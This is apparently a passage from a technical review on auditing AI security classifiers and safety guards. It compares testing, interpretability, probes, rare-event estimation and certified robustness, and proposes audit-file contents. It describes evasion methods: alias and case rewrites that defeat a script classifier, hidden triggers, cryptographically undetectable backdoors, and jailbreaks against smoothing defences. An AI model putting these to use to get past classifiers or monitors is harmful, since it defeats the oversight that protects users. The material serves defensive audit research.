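A second experiment used models trained on data from real patients. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed them with eight unaltered ones. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using predictions alone, and a script written for the task found all 24 flaws. This left very little for internal access to add. Liu and Yang tried internal access only on two unaltered networks, where it barely improved the accuracy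 of Astra's descriptions, raising $R^2$ from 0.947 to 0.951.

This experiment is more informative about false leads. Astra listed an average of 10 problems for each flawed model and 17 for each unaltered one. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that the program couldn't find in the model at all. When Astra found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first, which would help a busy reader. But in 11 of the 21 runs on unaltered models that listed any problem, the program couldn't find the first one listed. The AuditBench score wouldn't reflect any of this, because an agent can make nine wrong guesses without lowering its score.

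### Probes for harmful intent

Internal access is also less useful if the auditor chooses the wrong tool for reading activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, with a probe that used a small number of sparse-autoencoder features. Both were built to detect harmful requests. The team expected the second probe to work better on unfamiliar data, because using only a few meaningful features should make it harder to rely on spurious correlations.

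They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training. They also included harmless instructions wrapped around harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Probes on single features couldn't fit even the training data well, while probes on about 20 features fit it well but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The autoencoder seems to discard useful information, since a linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUROC on unfamiliar data and almost nothing on familiar data.

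This comparison is between two uses of internal access, so it can't show whether access works better than testing. The near-perfect score also doesn't mean that a linear probe is ready for use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that such probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

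The sparse autoencoder did find a fault in the data, however. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. Smith and colleagues removed such formatting differences before the final comparison, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves. On the other hand, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, obtained similar results with simpler methods. And because the shortcut was in the data, an auditor could look for it with a sparse autoencoder from a different model. The auditor would need the classifier's training examples but not its activations.

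### Cheap tests and large search spaces

The main argument against examining a security classifier's internals is the amount of computation it takes. Testing one script takes one forward pass, a single run of the network. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so patching each head once on one pair of scripts takes about 1,000 passes, enough to test 1,000 rewritten scripts. Fetterman's rewrite benchmark found 19 misses with only 153 variants, and only 4 of those misses were in the family that his internal test had flagged. A rewrite that evades the classifier also proves a fault, whereas an unusual head or feature is only a reason to test further.

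But the forward pass may be the cheapest part of a test. Someone has to write each rewrite and check that it preserves the script's behaviour, and the number of possible rewrites grows very quickly. Suppose a script has 1,000 tokens and each has ten harmless substitutes. There are 10,000 ways to change one token, which a classifier that processes 100 scripts a second could get through in under two minutes. There are about 50 million ways to change two, which would take almost six days. An internal reading that correctly pointed to a few dozen tokens would make the search for pairs manageable. (So might gradients, which require access to the weights but no explanation of the mechanism.)

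Internal examination can also suggest tests that nobody had planned. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes bias audits that alter a concept in a language model's activations instead of changing words in its input. These audits often indicated substantial bias where the usual black-box test showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed the risk, so testing could have found the fault if someone had thought of the right test. Internal examination still helps, because an auditor with a fixed budget can't try every test. It may help most with a hidden trigger, such as a rare string that makes a classifier label any script benign, because ordinary rewrites of a script would almost never contain that string.

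The last argument for internal access is that it can help a developer work out what to repair. Liu and Yang's haemorrhage networks offer modest support. The goal was to raise the predicted log-odds of death for the women farmers by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. A script that edited the network directly, converting one hidden unit into a detector for that group, raised them by 1.51 and changed other patients' by 0.13 on average. Ordinary fine-tuning raised them by only 1.20 and changed other patients' by 0.10 on average. But this network had 209 parameters, and the script's designers already knew the fault. Toxicity filters have millions of parameters or more, and the repairs to them sometimes created many new misses.

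### An experiment that would decide it

A fair test would start with security classifiers whose faults are known to the organisers but not to the auditors. The organisers could plant some faults by training on data with a shortcut, and take others from released classifiers whose weaknesses were discovered later. They should include some classifiers without planted faults, as Taylor and colleagues did, and should not tell the auditors what kinds of fault to expect. Liu and Yang named all three kinds in their prompts, which made the search easier.

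The experiment would need at least two groups of teams, one with only the classifier's scores and one with its internals as well. Adding a third group that could use the weights to compute gradients and retrain the classifier, but had no interpretability tools, would help the organisers distinguish the value of access from the value of an explanation. Every team would have the same amount of money to cover working hours, computing and tool preparation. Training a sparse autoencoder and paying for a language model to write rewrites should both count towards a team's spending.

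Each team would report faults as classes of input that the classifier gets wrong. The organisers would generate new examples of each class and measure the error rate. A report would count as a fault if that rate exceeded a limit set in advance, and otherwise as a false lead. Teams would also get credit under this rule for real faults that nobody planted. Recording when each report arrived would show whether testing finds the same faults sooner. A group that finds fewer faults might still explain them better, so developers could repair the classifiers using each group's reports, and the organisers could count the repaired classifiers' misses and false alarms on fresh data.

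Such an experiment would have to be large. If testing finds 60% of the faults and internal access raises this to 75%, each group needs about 150 independent attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With three faults per classifier, 150 attempts would require 50 classifiers, or more if faults in the same classifier tend to be found or missed together. Human teams could hardly manage that many audits, but AI agents could. A few human teams could check whether the agents use the tools sensibly.

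The result would depend heavily on the mix of faults, so the organisers should report each kind separately. Testing will probably do better on single substitutions, such as the alias that defeated Foundation-Sec. Internal access has the best chance of finding more than testing does on hidden triggers and combinations of edits, where even millions of tests would cover only a small part of what an attacker could try.

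## From understanding a circuit to guaranteeing behaviour

Even after an audit finds many faults, the developer still wants to know how the classifier will handle untested inputs. An auditor can offer circuit evidence, test results or a proof, and these support claims of very different strength.

### Three claims about misses

Suppose that an audit report on a script classifier makes these claims:

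- The circuit claim: a few attention heads explain the decisions on the examples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$.
- The rate claim: misses are rare among malicious scripts from a distribution $D$, so that $P_{x \sim D}(m(x) < \tau) \le \varepsilon$.
- The every-input claim: the classifier misses no malicious script in a set $S$, so that $m(x) > \tau$ for every $x$ in $S$.

Only the every-input claim rules out a successful attack from within $S$, and neither of the others implies it.

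Testing can support a claim about a classifier's miss rate. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so 300 tests without a miss bound the miss rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound is roughly $3/n$, so it takes about 3,000 tests without a miss to reach 1 in 1,000 and about three million to reach 1 in a million.

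A classifier that misses 1 script in 1,000 would pass the 300 tests about 74% of the time. If an attacker tries 1,000 independent rewrites, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

Both calculations generously assume independence. If the 300 test scripts are variants of ten originals, they may contain little more information than ten tests. An attacker's attempts aren't independent either, because each may resemble or build on earlier ones. A thousand near-copies of a failed rewrite may all fail, but an attacker who learns from each failure could have a much higher than 63% chance of succeeding.

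The average miss rate can also be low even when one rewrite always defeats the classifier. Suppose one alias defeats the classifier every time, but only 1 in 200 malicious scripts in $D$ uses it. A random sample of 300 will contain no such script about 22% of the time. Even if the overall miss rate is below 1%, an attacker who uses the alias will succeed at the first attempt. Fetterman's misses were concentrated in this way.

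### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When failures are too rare for ordinary sampling, an auditor can look for them deliberately and correct for having done so. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating such probabilities in small transformers. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, which produces the rare output more often, and weights each one by its probability under $D$ divided by its probability under $Q$:

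$$P_{x \sim D}(\text{miss}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{miss}]\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

In an invented example, one malicious script in a million contains a certain string, and the classifier misses half of those scripts. The auditor builds a $Q$ in which one script in ten contains the string, then draws 1,000 scripts from it. About 100 contain the string, and the classifier misses about 50 of them. Each miss has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$, so the estimate is $50 \times 10^{-5}/1000$, or one in two million, which is correct. But the auditor had to know about the string or find it by searching, because a failure that $Q$ never produces adds nothing to the estimate.

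The other method, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its logits and extrapolates to estimate the probability of the rare output. This could in principle reveal a risk without an example of the failure. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, it did better than naive sampling but worse than importance sampling, so searching for inputs was more useful than reading the model's internals. They conclude that stronger guarantees about worst-case performance will need new methods.

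*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one script in ten has a margin below 5, one in ten of those has a margin below 4, and so on down to the threshold, six steps in all, the miss rate is one in a million. The auditor can estimate this rate without drawing a million samples, but needs a way to generate more scripts like the ones that reached each step. The paper describes its method as diagnostic rather than defensive, and stresses that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

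A more ambitious idea is to calculate the probability from the weights, without running samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that tracks an approximate distribution of activations through the layers of a network. If this worked on a security classifier, a developer could train the classifier to avoid a dangerous failure that had never occurred in training. However, the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random weights.

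All of these estimates support claims about rates. A correct estimate of one in a million for scripts in $D$ doesn't limit an attacker, who can write scripts outside $D$.

### What a circuit leaves open

A correct claim about one circuit does not rule out other circuits that produce the same label. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with six components. The network takes two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines its components' outputs by XOR (written $\oplus$), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Its output always equals $x_2$. The first component computes $x_2$ by itself. The second and fourth do so together, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. These two circuits share no components, yet each agrees with the whole network on every possible input. An analyst could therefore verify one of them completely and have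 no reason to suspect the other exists.

Components that had no effect on the analyst's examples are a more serious problem for security. Suppose that a classifier's margin is the sum of the contributions of a known circuit and one MLP block. The block adds 0 on every script the analyst has, and −10 on any script that contains a certain rare string. On the analyst's scripts, patching the block changes nothing, and the circuit has a faithfulness of 1. If an attacker adds the string to a malicious script with a margin of +4, the margin falls to −6. The claim about the circuit is still true, because it covers only the analyst's scripts.

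The rare string could be an accident of training, or the developer or a supplier could have planted it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no efficient test of its outputs will detect. Under the same assumptions, no efficient inspection of the weights will detect it either in some simple kinds of model. An auditor who finds no planted fault should therefore report what the search covered and not claim that the classifier has none.

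### Turning an interpretation into a proof

In principle, a proof can use an interpretation of a model to cover inputs that nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks, and it reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest.

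A computer can check all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This is a valid proof, but checking every input becomes infeasible when inputs are longer. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs based on how the models work. They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to most.

One proof uses the model's structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mathematical argument shows that if the model is right on the simplified versions of a sequence, it is also right on the sequence itself. Shorter proofs rely on more of the interpretation and check fewer cases. Whatever the interpretation leaves unexplained, the proof has to assume that it takes the most harmful value possible. These are the averages over the 151 models:

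| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the interpretation to check fewer cases | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | about $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row takes about four million times less compute than the one in the first row, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 points lower. In later rows the bound worsens quickly, although the models themselves are right 99.9% of the time.

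Gross and colleagues attribute the main difficulty to unexplained errors that compound. When they replaced each of four matrices with a simpler approximation, the separate errors were small. But the proof had to allow for their worst possible combination, which made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

The problem grows with the size of the model. Suppose a classifier has 100 components, each of which shifts the margin by an unexplained amount of up to 0.1 in either direction. If the signs are random, the shifts largely cancel and the total is typically 1 or less. A proof that doesn't establish this cancellation must allow for a total of 10, which is enough to reverse a margin of +4. Foundation-Sec has over 1,000 attention heads, and in a deep network later layers can also amplify the errors of earlier ones.

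Even a good bound of this kind only limits the error rate, though it does so without sampling error. An accuracy of at least 95.3% still allows errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and an attacker needs only one. A proof also needs an exact specification, which this task has in "output the largest number", but nobody has an equally exact definition of a malicious script.

### Proving that a circuit agrees with its model

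Hadad and colleagues avoid the need for a definition by certifying that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's output for every input in a continuous region. One such region is the set of all images that differ from a given photograph by a small amount in each pixel. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that analyses whole ranges of inputs, then either proves that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ in that region or fails to do so.

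They tested image models on four datasets and compared certified circuits with ordinary ones, which the same search had found by checking agreement only on sampled images:

| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that held over the whole region | Time to find an ordinary circuit | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
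| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. More than half of the ordinary circuits failed on every dataset, which is strong evidence that agreement on sampled inputs is a weak predictor of agreement even on nearby inputs.

The certificate does not show that the model is right. If a classifier labels every file in a region benign and the circuit does the same, the circuit passes, even if all the files are malicious. To make a claim about every input in the region, an auditor would also have to prove that the circuit's margin stays at least $\delta$ above the threshold throughout it. But certifying the circuit already requires the verifier to analyse the full model. An auditor with enough computing power for that could use the verifier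 to check directly whether any input in the region gets the label "benign", without finding a circuit. The certified circuit is valuable as a more reliable explanation.

Verifiers also can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, as Hadad and colleagues acknowledge. Scripts and prompts have no equivalent of a small change to every pixel.

### A boundary around harmful activations

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, moved the problem from text to activations, where small changes do make sense. They trained three guards, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and collected the final activations of 10,000 toxic texts. They then drew a box around these activations and asked whether the guard would label everything inside it toxic. The last step of each guard is a weighted sum followed by a function that always rises, so the lowest score in the box has an exact formula.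 If coordinate $i$ has weight $w_i$ and runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lowest raw score is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

If $z_{\min}$ is above the threshold, the guard catches every activation in the box. All three guards failed this test, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. Kezins and colleagues present these failures as proof of safety holes that red-teaming could miss.

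A box fails if it contains even one known miss, so the large box was certain to fail. It contains the activations of all 10,000 texts, and an ordinary test had already found that each guard scored some of those texts at 0.07 or less, far below its threshold.

A guard with no known misses could easily fail too, because a box with many dimensions is mostly empty. Suppose that an activation has 768 coordinates, each between −1 and +1, that every weight is 0.05 and that $b$ is 4. If the coordinates vary independently and uniformly, scores cluster around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so a negative score is more than five standard deviations below the mean. But the lowest-scoring corner of the box has a score of $4 - 768 \times 0.05 = -34.4$. There may be no text that produces an activation near that corner, and Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn a corner back into text.

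Their alternative fits bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculates the share of the fitted distribution above the threshold. At the best threshold for each guard, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On 100 toxic test texts, the same guards caught 85, 100 and 86. The large differences for Llama and BERT suggest that the fitted distributions match real activations poorly. With a lower threshold, BERT's calculated share rose to 100%, although known toxic texts still scored below that threshold. The guard also raised false alarms on 59 of 100 benign texts at this lower threshold.

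The method also doesn't verify anything before the last layer, so it doesn't show which texts will end up in the region. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a method for keeping a language model's activations within a region learned from safe examples, disclaims a worst-case guarantee for a similar reason. Safety data are finite, and an internal state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text.

### Certificates for a limited number of edits

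Some methods do prove claims that hold for every text input. The most practical is randomised smoothing, which changes how the classifier reaches its decision. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that deletes each token of the input with some probability $p$, labels what is left, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

The basic argument is short. Suppose that an attacker replaces $r$ tokens. With probability $p^r$, a shortened copy has lost all of them, and then it is the same as a copy of the original. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes. If the winning label had a share $\mu$, it is still sure to win a two-way vote as long as

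$$\mu - (1 - p^r) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.98$, the guarantee holds for up to six token replacements, whichever tokens the attacker chooses. It also covers insertions and deletions. Because sampling only estimates the vote share, the guarantee comes with a stated confidence level.

Huang and colleagues delete more tokens from longer texts, which can lose more and still be classified correctly. On four tasks, including spam detection, this raised the average number of certified edits by over 50% compared with earlier methods and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. They also report that the number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that may mean only about five more edits, because each further replacement can multiply the number of possible texts by millions.

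Other approaches certify less. The method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) needs only one run of the classifier per text, whereas Huang and colleagues' method uses 4,000 shortened copies of each text. On a dataset of news articles, Abad Rocamora and colleagues proved that the label was correct and would not change under one edit for 38.8% of texts, and under two edits for 13.9%.

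These certificates are useful against an attacker who has to keep changes small. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a syntactic surrogate for attacks that preserve meaning. It's a poor surrogate for scripts, because an attacker can add hundreds of tokens of harmless code without changing what a script does. A single edit can also turn a benign script into a malicious one. If a certificate guarantees the same label for both versions, one of them must be misclassified. Heavy deletion is also risky if a script's harm depends on one command, because with $p = 0.9$, any given token will be missing from about nine in ten copies.

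A certificate can also rest on a false assumption. SmoothLLM, a defence for chat models, changes characters in copies of the prompt and combines the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak stops working completely once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates decline gradually, and replaced the assumption with a probabilistic one based on measurements of known attacks. The new guarantee is more realistic, but a new kind of attack might not follow the measured pattern.

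A recent malware certificate has a more basic fault. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes each executable by 2,381 features and classifies it by a vote over 50 altered copies of that description. Each copy sets about 20% of the features to zero and adds random noise to a tenth of the rest. The paper then calculates a safe radius with the formula $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$, which is valid when every feature receives noise, but here most features receive none.

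As a counterexample, suppose a classifier flags a file when one feature is above 0.5, and a malicious file has a value of 0.501. About 72% of copies leave this feature untouched and 8% add noise to it, so around 76% of the votes are for "malicious". With 50 copies and their settings, the formula gives a radius of at least 0.02. Yet lowering the feature by 0.002, to 0.499, leaves about 4% of the votes for "malicious" and reverses the label.

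The experiments are also a weak test. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a tool that changes a program's code but preserves its function. The unprotected classifier still detected 99.80% of the rewritten files, and the smoothed one detected 99.86%.

### Rewrites that can only add

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) argues that a limit on the size of a change is the wrong constraint for malware. Nobody looks at the binary, so an attacker can change as much as they like provided the program still works. The attacker is constrained by the kind of change available. Without the source code, they can easily add sections or imported functions to a program but have difficulty removing them.

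A classifier is monotone if raising any feature never lowers its malicious score. If the available transformations can only increase each feature or leave it unchanged, as with the number of imported functions, then no sequence of them can change a monotone classifier's verdict from "malicious" to "benign".

The choice of features matters as much as the classifier. A count of suspicious strings satisfies the condition, but the proportion of suspicious strings doesn't, because an attacker can lower it by adding harmless ones. A monotone classifier also can't treat anything an attacker can add as evidence of innocence. This discards a lot of useful information and can greatly reduce performance. With 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues selected by hand, an ordinary neural network had an AUC of 89.9% and a monotone one had 69.0%.

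Both networks also resisted all eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples. By the calculation for 300 tests, this bounds the success rate of those particular attacks at about 1.5%. The attack test can't distinguish the network with a guarantee from the one without. The guarantee lowers AUC by 21 points and holds only while the list of available transformations is complete, and an attacker who has the source code can also remove imports.

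Replacing one function with an equivalent one breaks the condition, because one count falls as the other rises. If a program calls CreateFile three times and the attacker replaces one call with CreateFileEx, the counts change from 3 and 0 to 2 and 1. Gimenez and colleagues point out that a feature that adds the two counts would stay at 3. Their framework, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. With a larger set of features, it reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted 96% of the attacks, but they call it only empirically robust, because an attacker may use a transformation that the examples lacked.

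### Making the versions identical

Adding the two counts works because it removes the difference before it can affect the classifier. The same idea gives a guarantee against case changes with very little work. "Invoke-Expression" has 16 letters, each upper or lower case, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to write it, all of which PowerShell treats alike.

At 100 scripts a second, an auditor could test every casing of that command in one script in about 11 minutes, and a clean result would prove an every-input claim for that script. With two such commands there are 4.3 billion combinations, which would take about 16 months. If preprocessing instead converts every script to lower case, all the versions become the same text. For any classifier $f$ and normalising function $g$,

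$$g(x') = g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; f(g(x')) = f(g(x)).$$

The verdict is then the same for every casing of every script, and the proof needs no access to the classifier's weights or activations.

Lowercasing a script before classification gives every casing the same verdict, but that verdict may be wrong. Foundation-Sec missed one of Fetterman's lower-case rewrites of Invoke-Expression. If lowercasing the whole script had the same effect, the classifier would miss all 65,536 casings, including the original, which it had caught. A developer who adds lowercasing should therefore measure misses and false alarms again on lower-case scripts, and probably retrain the classifier on them.

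Normalising can also remove information. Encoded data in a script often depends on case, so two scripts with different payloads might become identical, and the classifier would have to give both the same label. A more careful normaliser would change only command names, but the guarantee would then depend on the normaliser identifying those names exactly as PowerShell does.

The approach works for rewrites that have a standard form which software can compute:

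| Rewrite | Can preprocessing make the versions identical? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Case change in a command name | Yes | Case matters elsewhere in the script |
| Built-in alias | Yes, with a complete table of aliases | A script can define new aliases |
| Extra spaces or comments | Yes, with an accurate parser | The parser may disagree with PowerShell |
| Invisible characters in a prompt | Yes, by deleting them | Some languages and emoji need them |
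| Command assembled at run time | Only in simple cases | The name may not exist until the script runs |
| Paraphrase of a prompt | No | Meanings have no standard wording |

Scripts are hardest to normalise when they assemble commands at run time. A normaliser can join two fixed pieces of text, but a script can also compute a command name from the date or from a file it downloads. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, so no normaliser can cover all behaviour-preserving rewrites. A developer could still send any script that builds command names at run time to a sandbox or a human reviewer, whatever the classifier's score. This rule would hold for every script in which the preprocessing software recognises the construction, but it would also delay administrators' scripts that use it legitimately.

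## What an auditor would need to see

A proof like the one for case changes covers one class of input, so a decision to release a whole classifier will rest on a mixture of proofs, tests and internal evidence. The audit file should record that evidence in enough detail for a second auditor to check the verdict.

The file should begin with the claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that an audit define its claim, the system boundary, the types of disturbance and failure, the deployment contexts and the assumptions, and justify any exclusions. For a script classifier, the claim might be that it misses at most 5% of malicious scripts in each of twelve listed classes of rewrite, at a threshold of 0 and for scripts of up to 12,000 characters. A test can refute that claim, but it can't refute a claim that the classifier is "robust to obfuscation", because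 that doesn't specify which obfuscation or how many misses would be too many.

### The system and where it came from

The file should identify the exact weights, tokenizer, prompt template, preprocessing code and threshold that the developer will ship, because the same weights can behave very differently with another prompt or threshold, as Fetterman's classifier and SSL-AASIST did. It should also give the numerical precision of the weights, since developers often compress a model before release, and the resulting small changes in the margin can flip labels near the threshold. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, can identify each item.

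A hash doesn't prove that customers receive the audited version. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes early work on zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to show, without publishing the weights, that a cloud service runs the audited ones. A simpler but weaker check is to send the service some of the audit's inputs after release and compare the margins with those in the file.

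The auditor also needs the base model, because methods such as the sign test compare it with the fine-tuned version. It has to be the model that was fine-tuned, not another model derived from the same parent, as Llama was for Foundation-Sec.

The file should list each source of training data with its dates and its numbers of malicious and benign examples. The auditor can then see which sources contain only one class and retrain the classifier with each source held out, as Fomin did.

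### Attacks, rewrites and fresh inputs

For each class of rewrite, the file should give the rule for producing it and explain how to check that the script still does the same thing. It should also state what the attacker knows and can do, such as whether they can see scores and how many attempts they get. Finally, it should list which combinations of classes the developer chose to test, because twelve classes form 66 pairs and testing each class separately covers none of them.

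The auditor should also check that each rewrite changed something. *Auditing the Audit* identifies five faults in testing software that can silently alter or reverse an audit's conclusion. One is a perturbation that leaves the input unchanged. Suppose that a tool replaces a command with its alias, but 120 of the 200 test scripts don't contain the command. If the classifier misses 8 of the other 80, the report will give a miss rate of 4%, although the rate for the scripts that changed is 10%. When the paper applied a six-point check to its own tests of five safety benchmarks on two models, none of the ten results counted as confirmed.

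At least some of the test inputs should be ones the developer has never seen, preferably from new sources and collected after the training data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. This can happen even when the developer doesn't intend to cheat. Once a developer has studied the failures on a test set and retrained the classifier, that set has become training material, and the auditor needs another one.

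### Evidence about the circuit

A circuit claim should be as easy to refute as a claim about misses. For example, the developer could claim that patching four named heads from a matched benign script lowers the margin by at least 3 points on average and flips at least a quarter of the labels. The file should contain the matched pairs behind this claim, including those the classifier mislabelled, and state how many different scripts they cover. It should also give the raw margins for patching in both directions.

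Random controls show whether the named heads affect the margin more than other heads do. If patching four random heads from the same layers lowers the margin by 2.8 points, a 3-point fall from patching the named heads is almost no evidence that they matter more. The file should also report other defensible analyses, with a different metric, ablation method or pairing of scripts, and the share of them that support the same claim. An auditor can then use Mahale's filability rule to decide whether that share is high enough.

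The analyst should write down the circuit's predictions before anyone tests them, including which rewrites will cause misses and roughly how many. Mahale's study is a good model. He drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and kept a dated list of every departure from the plan, noting whether he decided on it before or after seeing the result. In an audit, someone who has seen only the classifier's scores should also make predictions. If ranking the command families by margin identifies the same weak ones as the circuit does, the circuit has added nothing to the search.

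After a repair, the auditor has to rerun all the tests on fresh inputs, not just those for the repaired fault, and count misses and false alarms separately. It is useful to compare the repaired classifier with the original after adjusting the original's threshold so that both raise the same number of false alarms. If they also miss the same number of attacks, the repair has done no more than a new threshold would.

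### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues compare what auditors can do with different kinds of access. Applied to a security classifier, and with reading activations separated from changing them, their comparison looks roughly like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Queries that return labels | Count misses and false alarms, test rewrites, delete words |
| Queries that return scores | Measure margins, compare thresholds, search for rewrites that lower the score |
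| Activations, read only | Train probes and look for information that the label doesn't reflect |
| Activations that the auditor can replace | Ablate and patch components, test circuit claims |
| Full weights | Compute gradients, retrain, run a verifier on small models |
| Training data and development records | Hold out sources, look for shortcuts in the data, find out what the developer already knows |

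Every audit needs query access to the classifier. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Queries provide that evidence only if the auditor runs them on the version the developer will ship, including its preprocessing.

An auditor can learn especially little from queries when a guard is part of a chat assistant. Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system. If the assistant refuses a harmful request, the auditor can't tell whether the guard blocked it or the language model declined it. A nearly useless guard might go unnoticed until the developer replaced the language model with a more compliant one.

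Developers may be reluctant to hand over weights, since a leak would let attackers study the classifier at leisure. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its parameters. This would let the auditor do patching, compute gradients and retrain the model. They also conclude that readers need to know what access the auditor had to interpret the results, so the file should record that too.

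Their paper makes a good case that more access permits more kinds of test. It doesn't show that those tests find more faults for the same money, so it makes sense to start with queries and use internal access for the questions they leave open. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, similarly treats behavioural tests as often adequate for narrow properties such as specified robustness, but not for claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. A miss rate for alias substitution is a narrow property, while a claim that no supplier has planted a trigger in the classifier is closer to a claim that hidden objectives are absent.

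### Proposed standards for mechanistic audits

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, argues that behavioural tests alone can't provide the guarantees regulators want. It sets eight requirements, which cover four kinds of work:

- Experts in the field define the safety properties. For a script classifier, malware analysts would decide what counts as a miss.
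- Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them.
- They translate the explanation into the experts' terms and estimate how much of the behaviour it covers.
- They verify that corrections last and check them for side effects.

The paper acknowledges that current methods fail two of the eight. They can't locate circuits automatically at scale or translate circuits faithfully into an expert's concepts with a measured coverage. If a regulator made all eight compulsory now, honest auditors would have to fail every large classifier. Requiring the coverage figure itself, however low, would be more useful. Fetterman's four Layer 12 heads cover only 30% of the decisions by a strict count of flipped labels. An expert who reads "the model detects malicious scripts through four heads" would probably assume a much higher figure.

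*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda with the same three applications as the workshop paper: checking whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, predicting new abilities and mapping dangerous combinations of abilities. In the proposed system, an expert asks in ordinary language why a model made a decision, and an AI agent finds the responsible components, explains them and carries out any correction the expert requests. The system doesn't exist yet, but two parts of the proposal would already be useful in an audit file.

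An auditor would need to see a test of what a component responds to. Barez gives the example of a component that is active when a medical model reads about a 72-year-old. It might detect old age or risk factors in general, and removing it would have very different effects in the two cases. The analyst can distinguish these explanations by testing the model on young patients with many risk factors and old patients with few. For a head that seems to detect download commands, the analyst could use benign scripts that contain the command and malicious scripts that download files without it.

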